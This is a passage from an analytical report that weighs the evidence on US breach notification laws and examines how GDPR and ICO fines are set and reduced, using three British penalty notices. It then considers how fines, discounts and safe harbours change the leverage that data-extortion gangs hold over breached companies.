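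The biggest flaw is in studies that count breaches. Before notification laws, companies could keep breaches secret, so most were never recorded. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and 20 become public. A law then cuts the total to 80, but half of those become public. Recorded breaches double from 20 to 40, so the law appears to have increased breaches even though it reduced them.

### Identity theft

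Romanosky and colleagues avoided this problem by counting identity theft complaints, which the FTC collects in the same way from every state. Identity theft is the use of someone else's personal details to obtain money or credit. The data had one observation per state for each half-year from 2002 to 2009, and the analysis allowed for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and credit freeze laws.

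In the journal version of their study, Romanosky and colleagues (2011) report that identity theft fell by 6.1% on average after a state adopted a breach notification law. In the manuscript version, the fall is 5.7%, or about 13,600 fewer complaints a year. An early draft, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008), found no statistically significant effect. It used data up to 2006, when 28 states had a law, and 19 of them had adopted it that year. The later versions added three years of data and 17 more states.

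The journal abstract describes the 6.1% as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the model measures all reported identity theft. The abstract also says that company breaches cause at most 35% of the cases with a known source. If the laws affect only those cases, they must have prevented about 17% of them to lower the total by 6.1%.

A 6.1% reduction in identity theft is a lot to expect from letters that many people ignore. In a survey the manuscript cites, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach notices. After the data broker ChoicePoint lost the records of 163,000 people, fewer than 10% of them accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. Perhaps the news coverage that followed the laws made people more careful in general, which would reduce other kinds of identity theft too. The true effect may also be smaller, since the manuscript's margin of error runs from 1.7%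 to 9.8%.

The effect may also fade. In the manuscript it is clearest about a year after adoption, at 3%, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero at six or eighteen months. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that people took more care for a while and then grew used to the notification letters.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, repeated the analysis with 15 years of data. They found almost the same fall for 2005 to 2010, about 5%. For 2005 to 2019, the estimate shrank to 3%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the early benefit didn't last.

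Their own year-by-year figures for identity thefts are less discouraging. The number was about 9% lower one year after adoption and 22% lower after four years, and the fall is statistically significant in each of the first five years. Later estimates are also negative but too uncertain to interpret.

### Which parts of the laws matter

No two states have quite the same law, and Kesari used the differences to find out which features help, applying the synthetic control method to FTC identity-theft reports from 2000 to 2020. For each state that adopted a feature, this method compares the state with a weighted mix of states without that feature, choosing the weights so that the mix matches the state's history up to the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the state and the mix afterwards.

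| Feature of the law | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator as well | −9.6% |
| Fixed time limit for notifying people | −9.3% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Right of the people affected to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches that pose little risk | +4.9% |

Kesari's largest figure, a fall of 11.5%, belongs to laws that cover encrypted data stolen along with its key.

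Kesari's summary of these results gives no margins of error. The estimate for time limits is the least reliable, because the artificial twins tracked the real states less closely before the change than they did for any other feature. Kesari also estimates each feature separately, so if a state added a time limit and a duty to tell the regulator in the same year, the same fall would count in both rows.

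The last row is the most surprising, since it implies that making companies report even harmless breaches leads to more identity theft. Kesari favors the explanation that an exemption rewards good security, because a company has to investigate before it can claim that a breach poses little risk, and a well-prepared company is more likely to qualify. Kesari sees little evidence that more notices simply prompt more people to report thefts. An earlier regression by Sullivan and Maniff, with data up to 2015, had results in the opposite direction for risk exemptions and time limits. Both analyses found that notifying regulators helps.

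That agreement complicates any attempt to weaken penalty leverage. Telling a regulator seems to be among the most useful things a breached company can do for the people affected, but it can also lead to a fine, so gangs offer to help companies avoid reporting the breach. Kesari can't say why telling a regulator works. Regulators may warn the public more effectively than a company's letter, or companies may take security more seriously when a regulator will hear about their failures.

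### The number of breaches

Vaaler and Greenwood mainly asked whether the laws reduce breaches themselves. They used a list of more than 9,000 breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit, to count the breaches and the records lost in each state in each year from 2005 to 2019. Neither number fell after a state adopted a law, even when they looked separately at hacks, at employees' mistakes, or at laws that let people sue.

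They knew about the recording problem. Fourteen states began to publish breach reports during those years, and California started only in 2012, nine years after its law took effect. So they repeated the analysis without the breaches that came from state attorneys general, and again with health-care breaches, which the Clearinghouse gets largely from the federal health department. The results didn't change. These checks help, but they can't correct for breaches that companies would have hidden before the law and disclosed to anyone after it.

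Vaaler and Greenwood call their results "precisely estimated" zeros, which is too strong. They treat an effect as negligible if it is smaller than 36% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the figures vary. By that test, a law that cut the number of records lost by four-fifths could still count as having a negligible effect.

Vaaler and Greenwood's pooled estimate for records lost has a further weakness. Only about 15% of its weight comes from comparing states that had just adopted a law with states that hadn't yet, and those comparisons show a large fall. The other 85% comes from comparisons with states that already had a law. A newer method that avoids most of this problem also showed no drop, but the pooled figure is not proof that the laws did nothing.

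Vaaler and Greenwood may also have some of the dates wrong. They date Florida's law to 2014, Texas's to 2009, and Connecticut's and Vermont's to 2012. Romanosky and colleagues date Florida's and Texas's to 2005, Connecticut's to 2006 and Vermont's to 2007. The later dates probably mark rewritten versions of existing laws. If so, Vaaler and Greenwood counted several years with a law as years without one, which would make any effect look smaller.

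Researchers who compared individual firms instead of whole states reached the opposite conclusion. They also made use of the fact that states adopted the laws at different times, and they found significantly fewer breaches at firms after a law took effect. The drop was larger among firms that depended on sensitive customer data, held more digital assets or operated under stricter privacy rules. Firms under the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

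The recording problem makes this result more impressive, because a law that forces companies to disclose breaches should push the recorded number up. The result could also mean that companies noticed fewer thefts and so had fewer to report. Romanosky and colleagues warned in the 2008 draft that if disclosing a breach costs too much, a company has less reason to install tools that would detect one. But firms that were hiring IT specialists and repairing their controls probably weren't trying to avoid finding breaches.

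Vaaler and Greenwood summarise two other studies relevant to whether companies obey the laws. Nieuwesteeg found that the laws led to more notifications, though companies still reported an extremely small share of breaches. Laube and Böhme showed with a mathematical model that mandatory reporting is unlikely to reduce breaches much, even under optimistic assumptions, because regulators find it hard to set the right audits and sanctions. In terms of the worked example, a duty to report achieves little if the penalty for concealment is small or unlikely.

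### Do companies invest, and do customers punish them?

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, directly measured one security practice, keeping web-server software up to date. Web servers usually send their software version to visitors, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had stored this information. Murciano-Goroff used it to build a monthly record for 213,810 American companies between 2000 and 2018.

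To measure the effect of California's law, Murciano-Goroff compared Californian businesses with similar ones elsewhere between 2000 and 2005, leaving out the neighbouring states. The comparison included only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, grocery stores and doctors' practices. A florist in Ohio has few Californian customers and so had little reason to react to the law, which makes it less likely that the law also affected the comparison group.

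California's breach notification law led companies there to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. The low end is about ten days. Companies with older software suffered more hacks. For a busy health-care website in 2017, the predicted chance of a publicised hack within a year was 1.0% with month-old software and 1.4% with year-old software. At that rate, software 2.8% newer would cut a 1.4% risk to about 1.39%. Murciano-Goroff calls the law's effect modest, though "tiny" would be fairer for software updates alone. Companies may also have improved things outsiders can't see, such as staff training or monitoring.

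*Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* (Boasiako and Keefe, 2021) used the same staggered dates and found that American companies held more cash after their state passed a law. Companies that suffered a breach held even more cash, raised less money from outside and invested less. So managers did expect breaches to cost more once they had to disclose them, which is one step in the legislators' reasoning. Holding more cash doesn't prevent breaches, though. The extra cash could also pay a ransom, but the results don't show whether companies used it that way.

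The legislators' theory also works only if customers care about breaches. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* using Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, which lost 56 million card numbers to hackers in 2014. They had one large bank's debit-card transactions at 302 stores over 20 weeks around the news of the breach. Since the breach affected every store, they compared the 188 stores with a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles, where angry customers could easily switch, with the 114 that had none nearby.

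Sales and visits at the stores near a Lowe's didn't fall relative to the other stores. Hydari and colleagues conclude that notification laws may be ineffective, because companies don't lose the customers they should be afraid of losing.

The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which covers one retailer over ten weeks. The comparison would miss customers who cut back equally at all stores, and it covers only people who paid with one bank's debit cards. The news came from the journalist Brian Krebs rather than a legal notice, so the study tests the effect of publicity in general. Customers may also react differently to a breach at a hospital or a dating site than to one at a shop that sells timber, especially when their bank replaces a stolen card for free.

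Other evidence does suggest that customers and investors punish a breached company only briefly. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of a retailer where hackers had reached only one sales channel. Customers of that channel spent less for a while, and some moved to the retailer's other channels. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 0.6% fall in share prices on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, an effect that soon faded. The clothing retailer TJX put the cost of a 2007 breach at $178 million, and its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later.

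If customers forgive this quickly, most of the pressure to invest in security must come from fines and lawsuits, which are also the costs that gangs quote to victims.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is within the margins of error. The table shows the estimated change after a law took effect or, for Home Depot, after news of the breach. The range on the right is the 95% interval, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere in it.

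| What the researchers measured | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-theft reports, 2002–2009 (Romanosky and colleagues, manuscript) | −5.7% | −9.8% to −1.7% |
| Identity-theft reports, 2005–2010 (Vaaler and Greenwood) | −5% | −9% to −1% |
| Identity-theft reports, 2005–2019 (Vaaler and Greenwood) | −3% | −8% to +2% |
| Recorded breaches, 2005–2019 (Vaaler and Greenwood) | −4% | −24% to +21% |
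| Records lost, 2005–2019 (Vaaler and Greenwood) | +16% | −71% to +356% |
| Sales at Home Depot stores near a Lowe's (Hydari and colleagues) | 0% | −16% to +19% |
| Visits to the same stores (Hydari and colleagues) | +1% | −5% to +7% |

The identity-theft studies hardly conflict, since all three rows are consistent with either a lasting fall of 6% or a fall that began at 5% and then faded. The figures for breaches and lost records are too uncertain to distinguish a very good law from a bad one. Only the firm-level study of breaches clearly disagrees with Vaaler and Greenwood. It may have had a better chance of detecting an effect, because a state's yearly total mixes companies that changed their habits with many that didn't.

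A law's effect also depends on when it was passed. Early notices probably got more attention than later ones, and companies that had already changed their practices to comply with California's law had little left to change when a late state passed its own. Kesari offers this as a reason why reports of identity theft rose in some late-adopting states, including Texas and Florida, after their laws passed. If Romanosky and colleagues have the dates right, though, those two states were not late adopters.

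Breach notification laws appear to have reduced identity theft by a few per cent, and probably by more where companies must also tell a regulator. They have prompted some firms to take security more seriously, but nobody has shown a large fall in breaches across a whole state. These gains are modest, but preventing identity theft is only part of what a notice is for. Someone whose therapy notes are on a leak site can't freeze them like a credit file, but would still want to know they had been leaked.

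### Evidence from outside the United States

Nearly all measurements of the laws' effects come from the United States, because its states passed similar laws at different times. The GDPR began to apply throughout the EU on the same day in May 2018, so there were no member states without the law to compare. When hackers struck Uber in 2016, the Netherlands already required companies to report breaches and Britain didn't. Comparing the two is possible in principle, but with only two countries, any other difference between them could explain the result.

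The rise in incidents reported to the UK regulator is also inconclusive. As with the American breach counts, nobody knows how much of the rise comes from more attacks and how much from more companies reporting them.

### Ransom payments

No published study appears to have tested whether breach notification laws change how often or how much victims pay extortionists. Most of the data above come from before 2020 and concern thieves who use or sell personal details, not extortionists who demand money from the breached company to keep the data secret.

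Theory doesn't settle whether notification laws weaken extortionists. In the worked example, suppose the firm had no duty to report and owed the €1.0m fine for weak security only if the regulator found out. If the firm refused to pay the gang, the gang would publish and the regulator would find out 90% of the time, so the expected fine would be €0.9m. If it paid, the chance would be 30% and the expected fine €0.3m. The gang's leverage would be the difference, €0.6m, which is more than twice the €0.25m it has when the law requires a report and punishes concealment. In this example, the duty weakens the gang because a firm that refuses to pay reports the breach and faces a known fine, while hiding the breach carries an extra penalty.

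The reverse holds for the obscure firm whose leak-site post raises the chance of discovery only from 30% to 35%. The duty to report and its concealment penalty increase the amount the firm saves by paying from €0.05m to €0.125m. So the same law could lower payments by well-known victims and raise them among obscure ones.

The long fall in payment rates since 2019 is weak evidence about the effect of breach notification laws, because all 50 states already had one by 2018. Coveware credits the fall to better advice about the duty to notify, which would be an indirect effect of the laws, but payment rates alone can't show that this is the cause.

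A good test would compare how often victims paid before and after their state changed its law with how often victims paid in states that changed nothing. It could use Alabama, Delaware, Illinois, Arkansas, Rhode Island and Texas, which began requiring notice to a regulator between 2018 and 2020, the same years that gangs took up data extortion on a large scale. Kesari had to leave these six states out because too little time had passed to see the results.

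The design would need three precautions:

- It should include only victims with local customers or patients, such as school districts, clinics and small firms, for the reason that led Murciano-Goroff to study florists and restaurants. A national company answers to every state's law at once.
- The payment records should come from negotiators and insurers. Leak sites won't do, because they mostly leave out victims that paid.
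- The researchers should record what each victim believed about fines when it decided. Otherwise, they couldn't tell a change in real penalty leverage from a change in perceived leverage.

The main obstacle is sample size. Detecting a change of ten percentage points would take roughly 600 to 800 victims in each of four groups (before and after, in both sets of states), so negotiating firms would have to pool their cases for this test too.

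American health law allows a second test, because its 60-day deadline for telling the federal health department applies only to breaches affecting 500 or more people. A clinic that lost 490 patients' records is otherwise much like one that lost 510, so if ransom payments were noticeably more or less common just above the threshold, the faster reporting would be the likely cause. The test is weaker if clinics undercount to stay below 500, because a clinic tempted to do that is probably also tempted to pay the attackers to keep quiet.

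## How large fines are and how they should be set

A gang that wants to frighten a victim quotes the statutory maximum fine. Regulators rarely impose fines near that maximum, and they fine very few of the organisations that report a breach. This weakens the gang's argument, but it also makes fines less likely to push companies to protect data better.

### What regulators impose

European regulators issued about €1.2bn of GDPR fines in the year from 28 January 2025, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which covers the UK as well as the EU. Most of that was for violations unrelated to stolen data. apd.cat's *Europe imposed more than 330 sanctions for data protection in 2025* lists four fines totalling €1,005m, one against TikTok, two against Google and one against the retailer SHEIN. It gives a slightly lower overall total of €1,150m and attributes more than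 €1,030m of it to companies that used personal data without a sufficient legal basis. That leaves at most about €120m for security failures and everything else. Four security fines that DLA Piper describes add up to about €51m, so security failures account for roughly 4% to 10% of the total.

Fines for poor security make up a much larger share of the number of fines. apd.cat counts 97 of them in 2025, up from 69 the year before. Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, puts the share at 29% of all fines. The two figures agree, probably because both come from the same public database.

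Organisations reported an average of 443 breaches a day over the year DLA Piper covered, or about 162,000. With 97 security fines, that is about one fine for every 1,700 notices, or 0.06%. The estimate is rough because fines come years after the breach, some regulators keep them confidential, many notices concern small mishaps, and some security fines don't start with a notice.

The British figures are similar. Organisations sent the ICO about 10,600 notices in the same period, while Slaughter and May counts six GDPR fines in 2025, five of them after cyberattacks. That is one such fine for every 2,100 notices. If organisations reported cyber incidents all year at the record rate of summer 2026, five fines a year would be one for every 1,100 incidents. The ICO formally investigated 18 incidents that quarter. At that pace and the 2025 rate of fines, a company under formal investigation would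 have about a one in 14 chance of a fine.

The five fines ranged from £60,000 for the law firm DPP Law to £14m for the outsourcing company Capita, and totalled £20.7m. Spread over 5,500 cyber incidents a year, that is about £3,800 per incident. The higher maximum fine under the UK GDPR is £17.5m or 4% of turnover. A gang that quotes the £17.5m figure to a typical victim therefore overstates the expected fine by a factor of more than 4,000.

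A few victims are much more likely than average to be fined, because regulators pick out careless companies that hold a lot of sensitive data. The firm in the worked example, which expects a fine of €1.0m, is one of these. But a fine of that size is unusual. In GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a public database of fines, the £3.07m British fine in the entry *Advanced Computer Software Group Ltd* ranks as the 92nd largest of 3,059.

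Careless companies may now be more likely to be fined. In January 2026 France's regulator fined the telecoms group Free €15m and the state employment agency France Travail €5m for poor security (Solicitors Journal, *GDPR fines surge as France, U.K. lead*, 2026). DLA Piper expects more security cases, especially against suppliers that hold data for many customers. In Britain, though, more than seventy campaign groups, academics and privacy advocates complained in November 2025 of a "collapse in enforcement activity" at the ICO.

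Large fines also don't always survive an appeal. A Luxembourg court set aside Amazon's €746m fine in March 2026, according to CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026). The fine had been the second largest ever under the GDPR.

### How three British fines shrank

The ICO publishes its method for calculating fines, so a victim can see how a fine ends up much smaller than the statutory maximum. The ICO starts with a percentage of that maximum based on how serious the failure was, then reduces the amount for smaller companies. It adjusts the result for how the company behaved, checks whether the fine is proportionate, and applies a discount if the company settles.

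In August 2022, attackers broke into Advanced, which supplies software to the NHS, through a customer account protected only by a password. They took data on 79,404 people, some of it medical, and disrupted the NHS 111 phone line. The ICO's *Advanced penalty notice* (2025) criticises Advanced for not scanning its health systems for known weaknesses, although it scanned its corporate ones.

Capita lost the records of 6.66 million people in March 2023, many of them members of pension schemes it ran for other organisations. Its software raised a high-risk alert early in the attack, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer, according to the ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* (2025). The ICO fined the parent company and its pensions subsidiary separately.

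Attackers stayed in the network of South Staffordshire, a water company, for nearly two years. In December 2021 its security contractor was monitoring only 5% of its systems. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026), the attackers later published data on about 634,000 people. They had also tried and failed to send staff a ransom note. The company reported the breach two days before it found the note, so by then the attackers could no longer offer to keep the breach secret in return for payment.

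| Step | Advanced | Capita, parent company | Capita, pensions subsidiary | South Staffordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory maximum | £8.7m | £96.9m | £48.4m | £17.5m |
| Seriousness | 65% of maximum | 40% | 65% | 15% |
| Scaling for company size | 80% | None | None | 85% |
| Starting point | £4.52m | £38.7m | £31.5m | £2.23m |
| Adjustment for conduct | −15% | −15% | −20% | −20% |
| Adjustment to make the fine proportionate | None | −65% | −65% | −10% |
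| Settlement discount | −20% | About −30% | About −32% | −40% |
| Final fine | £3.08m | £8m | £6m | £0.96m |

Advanced paid 35% of its maximum possible fine, and South Staffordshire paid less than 6% of its own. Capita's two fines could not exceed £96.9m in total because the same failures led to both, and it paid 14% of that.

The ICO first proposed to fine Capita £45m and eventually fined it £14m, but Capita's good conduct was not the main reason for the lower figure. *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the ICO's public summary, could give the impression that it was, because it mentions Capita's improvements after the attack, its help for the people affected and its work with other regulators. According to the penalty notice, the ICO took about £12m off a combined starting point of £70m for conduct, and gave no credit for most of the security improvements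 because it expects those of any company. It then took off nearly £38m because it thought it disproportionate to impose two full fines on one group for the same facts. It also allowed for Capita's low profits and its admission of liability.

Advanced's fine fell for similarly mixed reasons. Pinsent Masons reports that the ICO cut it from a proposed £6.09m partly because Advanced had worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the police and the NHS, which led to a 15% reduction. The rest came from a lower rating for seriousness, the scaling for size and the settlement. Advanced says it spent more than £21m responding to the attack, nearly seven times the fine.

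Capita told the ICO about the breach roughly 14 hours after the ransomware ran, and asked for credit. It argued that refusing would encourage companies to wait until the last moment. The ICO replied that the law already requires notice without undue delay, so it gave credit only for reports that the law didn't require, such as Capita's call to the National Cyber Security Centre. The ICO's reading of the law is sound, but Capita's argument has merit, because a company that gains nothing by reporting on the first day might be tempted to use its three days to negotiate for the attackers' silence.

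### Size times probability

The usual theory of fines, which starts with the economist Gary Becker's work in 1968, holds that people who calculate are deterred by the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Catching offenders is expensive, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. So the state can save money by catching fewer people and fining each of them more, up to the most they can pay.

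European privacy law resembles this approach, since its maximum fines are high and it is rarely enforced with a fine. But for a one in 1,100 chance of a fine to deter as much as a certain fine of £10,000, the ICO would have to charge £11m for a failure that deserved £10,000. The GDPR rules that out, because every fine must be proportionate to its own case. A regulator that wants more deterrence therefore has to fine more companies, which means paying for more investigations.

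Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, gave Becker's offender the option of owning up. In their model an authority checks some people at random and fines those it catches. Anyone who reports an offence pays a fixed sum instead, and the authority doesn't check them. A calculating offender reports if:

fine for reporting ≤ chance of discovery × fine if discovered

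If offenders expect to pay the same whether or not they report themselves, the scheme deters as many people as before, and the authority saves the cost of checking those who come forward. Kaplow and Shavell show that this also holds when an act only sometimes causes harm, as when weak security may or may not lead to a breach.

In the worked example, the right-hand side is €0.75m and the fine for reporting is €1.0m, so the attacker's leverage is exactly €0.25m. Kaplow and Shavell's model has no blackmailer, but their condition for honest reporting is also the condition under which a gang cannot sell its silence.

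The regulator could close the gap by cutting the fine for reporting to €0.75m, raising the total for a hidden breach to €3.33m, or raising the chance of discovery to 40%. If every firm hides when hiding is cheaper, as the model assumes, the cut loses no deterrence. But many firms report because the law requires it, and the cut would weaken deterrence for them by lowering their fine by a quarter. The larger penalty for hiding avoids that loss, while better detection costs money.

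The less likely a hidden breach is to be discovered, the larger its fine must be relative to the fine for a reported one. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the fine for a hidden breach must be twice as large. If the chance is 5%, it must be twenty times as large, so a €1m fine for a reported breach would require a €20m fine for a hidden one, which is the GDPR's fixed maximum. What a firm can pay also limits the fine. If a clinic can pay at most €300,000 and has a 5% chance of being caught, a fine above €15,000 for a reported breach would make hiding the breach cheaper on average. Small organisations that are hard to monitor therefore need low fines for reported breaches.

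The GDPR's maximum fines are poorly set for discouraging concealment, because failing to disclose a data breach falls under the lower maximum while weak security can fall under the higher one. When one set of facts involves several violations, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the gravest. A regulator that fined a company close to the limit for poor security would have little room left to punish it for hiding the breach. But regulators usually fine so far below the limit that most could punish concealment much more harshly without a change in the law.

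Kaplow and Shavell also mention that self-reporting lets people pay a known amount instead of facing an uncertain penalty. Anyone who dislikes risk will pay a little extra for that certainty. Breached companies don't get it when they report. Capita waited two and a half years after its report to learn its fine, and South Staffordshire waited nearly four.

### Which fines attackers can exploit

Fines that a company will owe whether or not it pays the ransom give an attacker no leverage. These include fines for breaches that the company has already reported and fines for weaknesses that the regulator finds without a breach. DLA Piper reports that Germany's federal regulator fined a telecoms company €30m in 2025 for weak checks on customers' accounts, although nobody had complained or notified the regulator of a breach. Fines like this push companies to improve their security, but inspections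 are expensive and a regulator can visit only a few companies.

Fines that rise when stolen data appears online give attackers leverage, even over a company that has reported the breach. The ICO considered publication in South Staffordshire's case, but rated the failure at only 15% of the maximum. It rated Advanced's failure at 65%, although the attackers took data from an eighth as many people. Medical records and disrupted care seem to have mattered more than publication.

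In the published calculations, each five percentage points on the seriousness rating added about £240,000 to Advanced's fine and about £320,000 to South Staffordshire's, after all later reductions. The ICO lowered Advanced's rating from 70% to 65% partly because it had no evidence of actual harm to the people affected. If publication of the stolen data had produced such evidence and kept the rating at 70%, Advanced would have paid about £240,000 more. That amount gives gangs real leverage, but it is a small fraction of the sums they quote.

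Regulators could reduce the leverage that fines give extortionists by basing fines on the danger people were in once the thief had their data. The ICO already counts potential harm as well as actual harm. But it can't ignore publication altogether, because the GDPR tells regulators to consider the damage people have suffered.

Uncertainty about the size of a fine creates perceived leverage. South Staffordshire's maximum was 18 times its final fine, Capita's was 7 times and Advanced's was 3 times. A board that learns only the maximum in the first days after an attack can't tell which of these ratios will apply to it. Detailed penalty notices help, but they describe only companies that the regulator fined. Regulators could also publish, for each type of organisation, how many reported breaches they closed without a fine. Directors would then see that by far the most likely outcome is no fine.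 The AI-written reports O'Hare described leave out that outcome and present worst-case fines.

High maximum fines frighten boards, so lowering them would make a gang's letter less alarming. But it would also weaken the punishment for concealment, which needs to be large because so few hidden breaches are discovered. Lawmakers could instead keep the high maximum for companies that hide a breach and set a lower one for companies that report on time. A gang could then truthfully threaten a company that planned to obey the law with only the lower figure.

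### Whether fines improve security

Capita told the ICO that it didn't need a fine as a deterrent because the attack and the publicity had been deterrent enough. The ICO responded by citing an outside assessment from March 2024, a year after the attack, which found significant improvements at Capita but rated its security well below that of similar companies. The attack and publicity had therefore prompted some work by then, but not enough. It is unknown whether the fine prompted more, because the assessment was done eighteen months before the fine.

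The ICO argues more broadly that a fine warns other companies, particularly when the penalty notice explains how the attackers got in. It supports this with reasoning, not measurements. The record of earlier fines isn't encouraging. In October 2020 the ICO fined British Airways £20m and the hotel chain Marriott £18.4m after data breaches, yet Advanced, Capita and South Staffordshire all left basic weaknesses in place for at least another twenty months. Advanced and South Staffordshire both failed to fix Zerologon, a well-known flaw for which Microsoft had issued patches.

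This is weak evidence against fines, because companies that reacted to the British Airways case by fixing their systems don't appear in penalty notices. Totals don't help either, because security fines and breach notices both rose in 2025 but attackers were also more active. A better test would compare how security changed among a fined company's competitors after the fine with how it changed at similar firms elsewhere. Murciano-Goroff's records of web-server software would be one way to measure security.

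There is some theoretical reason to expect fines at their present level to have a small effect. A company weighing the cost of better security already has to consider losses like Advanced's £21m. A £3m fine adds about 15% to that, and only if the regulator acts. Fines should matter more when attackers steal data without encrypting it, because the company's systems keep running and it bears less of the harm. The people whose records are stolen bear the rest, and their losses cost the company nothing unless it is fined or sued.

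### Whether it is fair to fine a victim

Capita also objected that a fine was unfair because it was the victim of a criminal attack from Russia. It warned that outsourcing companies would avoid handling personal data or charge more for it, and that government departments would end up paying. The ICO thought this risk remote. It added that letting careless companies off harms competitors who have spent money on complying with the law.

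The objection is strongest where a company took reasonable care and attackers got in anyway. The GDPR already covers that case because it requires security appropriate to the risk, not perfect security. Capita had admitted that its security fell short, and the ICO fined it for its own decision to leave its monitoring team understaffed for months.

The people affected are victims too, and they had no say in how Capita protected their data. A person whose pension provider hired Capita could not have chosen a more careful company instead. Capita received 678 complaints and the ICO at least 93, and 3,973 people joined a legal claim. Sympathy for the attacked company is reasonable, but it is not a reason for those people to bear all the harm.

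Fines do little directly for people whose data is stolen, who must seek compensation through the courts. DLA Piper describes rulings in 2025 that made claims easier. The EU's highest court held that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves it. England's Court of Appeal held that claimants need not show that anyone else saw their data, as long as their fear is well founded. Ireland's Supreme Court warned that awards for distress alone would be "very, very modest". The English ruling also gives companies less reason to pay a gang to stop publication, since they may still face claims from people who reasonably fear misuse.

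Another objection is that a fine takes money the company needs for its defences. Fines arrive years after the emergency spending, which reduces the problem, and the company's size matters more than the timing. Capita's £14m fine was about 0.6% of its annual turnover, and the company held £254m in cash at the end of 2024. A small firm with no reserves might have to choose between paying the fine and employing a security engineer. The ICO allows payment by instalments, but reduces a fine for hardship only if the fine would "irretrievably jeopardise" the organisation's viability.

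The objection is even stronger for public bodies, because the money comes out of public services, and the ICO typically doesn't fine them for that reason. Capita asked for the same treatment because it does so much government work, but the ICO refused because Capita exists to make a profit for its shareholders. France takes a different view and has fined France Travail, a public body. A British hospital that reports a breach is therefore unlikely to be fined, so a gang that threatens it with a fine probably has little leverage unless the hospital's managers don't know the policy.

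## Protecting victims who report

A company that reports a breach gives the regulator initial evidence for a case against it. Lawmakers have tried to reduce this risk in three ways. A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for organisations that met a stated security standard before the attack. A discount lowers the fine for a company that reports promptly. A use limit stops the authorities from using the information in a victim's report to punish that victim.

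The worked example shows how each one changes the gang's leverage. The firm's expected fine is €1.0m if it reports the breach and €0.75m if it pays the gang and hides the breach. In the table below, amounts are in millions of euros, and leverage is the cost of refusing minus the cost of the cheaper of the two options open to a firm that pays. The use-limit rows assume that the regulator has a 30% chance of proving its case without the firm's report.

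| Protection | Refuse and report | Pay and hide | Pay and report | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Safe harbour that cancels the security fine, with a 50% chance that the firm qualifies | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30% discount for reporting | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Use limit, and the gang does nothing | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Use limit, and the gang sends the regulator the files if the firm refuses | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

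The last row shows a serious problem with use limits. A firm that reports under a use limit will probably escape the fine unless the regulator gets the evidence from someone else, and the gang has the evidence. The gang's files gave it little leverage when the firm owed €1.0m anyway, but under the use limit, whether the firm is fined at all depends on them, so the leverage nearly triples.

A discount avoids this weakness because the firm owes €0.7m wherever the evidence comes from. It also leaves 70% of the fine as an incentive to protect data, while the use limit leaves 30% unless someone else supplies the evidence.

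### Safe harbours for good security

Ohio passed the best-known American safe harbour in 2018. The Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354* gives a company an affirmative defence (one the company must prove) if it creates, maintains and complies with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised industry framework. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*, the defence covers tort claims, such as claims for careless harm, but not claims for breach of contract or of a statute.

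The Ohio law protects companies from some private lawsuits, but a gang can threaten an Ohio clinic with a federal health-privacy fine as effectively as before.

Other states have followed with laws of varying strength. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* compares several of them. Utah's defence also covers some claims outside tort. Connecticut lets people sue but generally rules out punitive damages, which courts award as punishment. Texas does the same, but only for small businesses. National Law Review's *Incident Response Defenses* (2025) describes these as businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Together, the two law-firm surveys name eight states, and Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) listed Oklahoma's law as the newest as of April 2026.

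For the people affected, the Texas law is arguably the best of the group, because they can still recover their losses while a careful company avoids punishment. Shook, Hardy & Bacon calls it the weakest of the group and regards it as a step backwards, and companies that want immunity would agree.

Tennessee's law is much harder to defend because it excuses ordinary carelessness. As Shook, Hardy & Bacon describes it, the law rules out class actions unless the company was grossly negligent or worse, regardless of its security programme. A customer who lost $200 is unlikely to sue alone, so without a class action most people have no practical way to recover their losses.

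A safe harbour could reward paperwork if courts look only at a company's written policies. A written programme could have made South Staffordshire's monitoring contract sound respectable, although the contractor watched only 5% of the systems. Ohio's law does require a company to "comply with" its written programme. Hunton Andrews Kurth warns companies that compliance is hard to prove because the frameworks are general, change often and usually come with no formal certificate. That difficulty protects the people affected, provided courts also look at what the company did.

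A safe harbour can reduce penalty leverage only if it covers regulators' penalties, as the US health-privacy amendment of January 2021 does. The amendment, Public Law 116-321, requires the federal health department to consider whether an organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months, such as those based on the frameworks of NIST, the US standards agency. If the organisation can show this, the department may reduce a fine, end an audit early or soften a settlement. The law also forbids the department from increasing a fine because an organisation lacked these practices.

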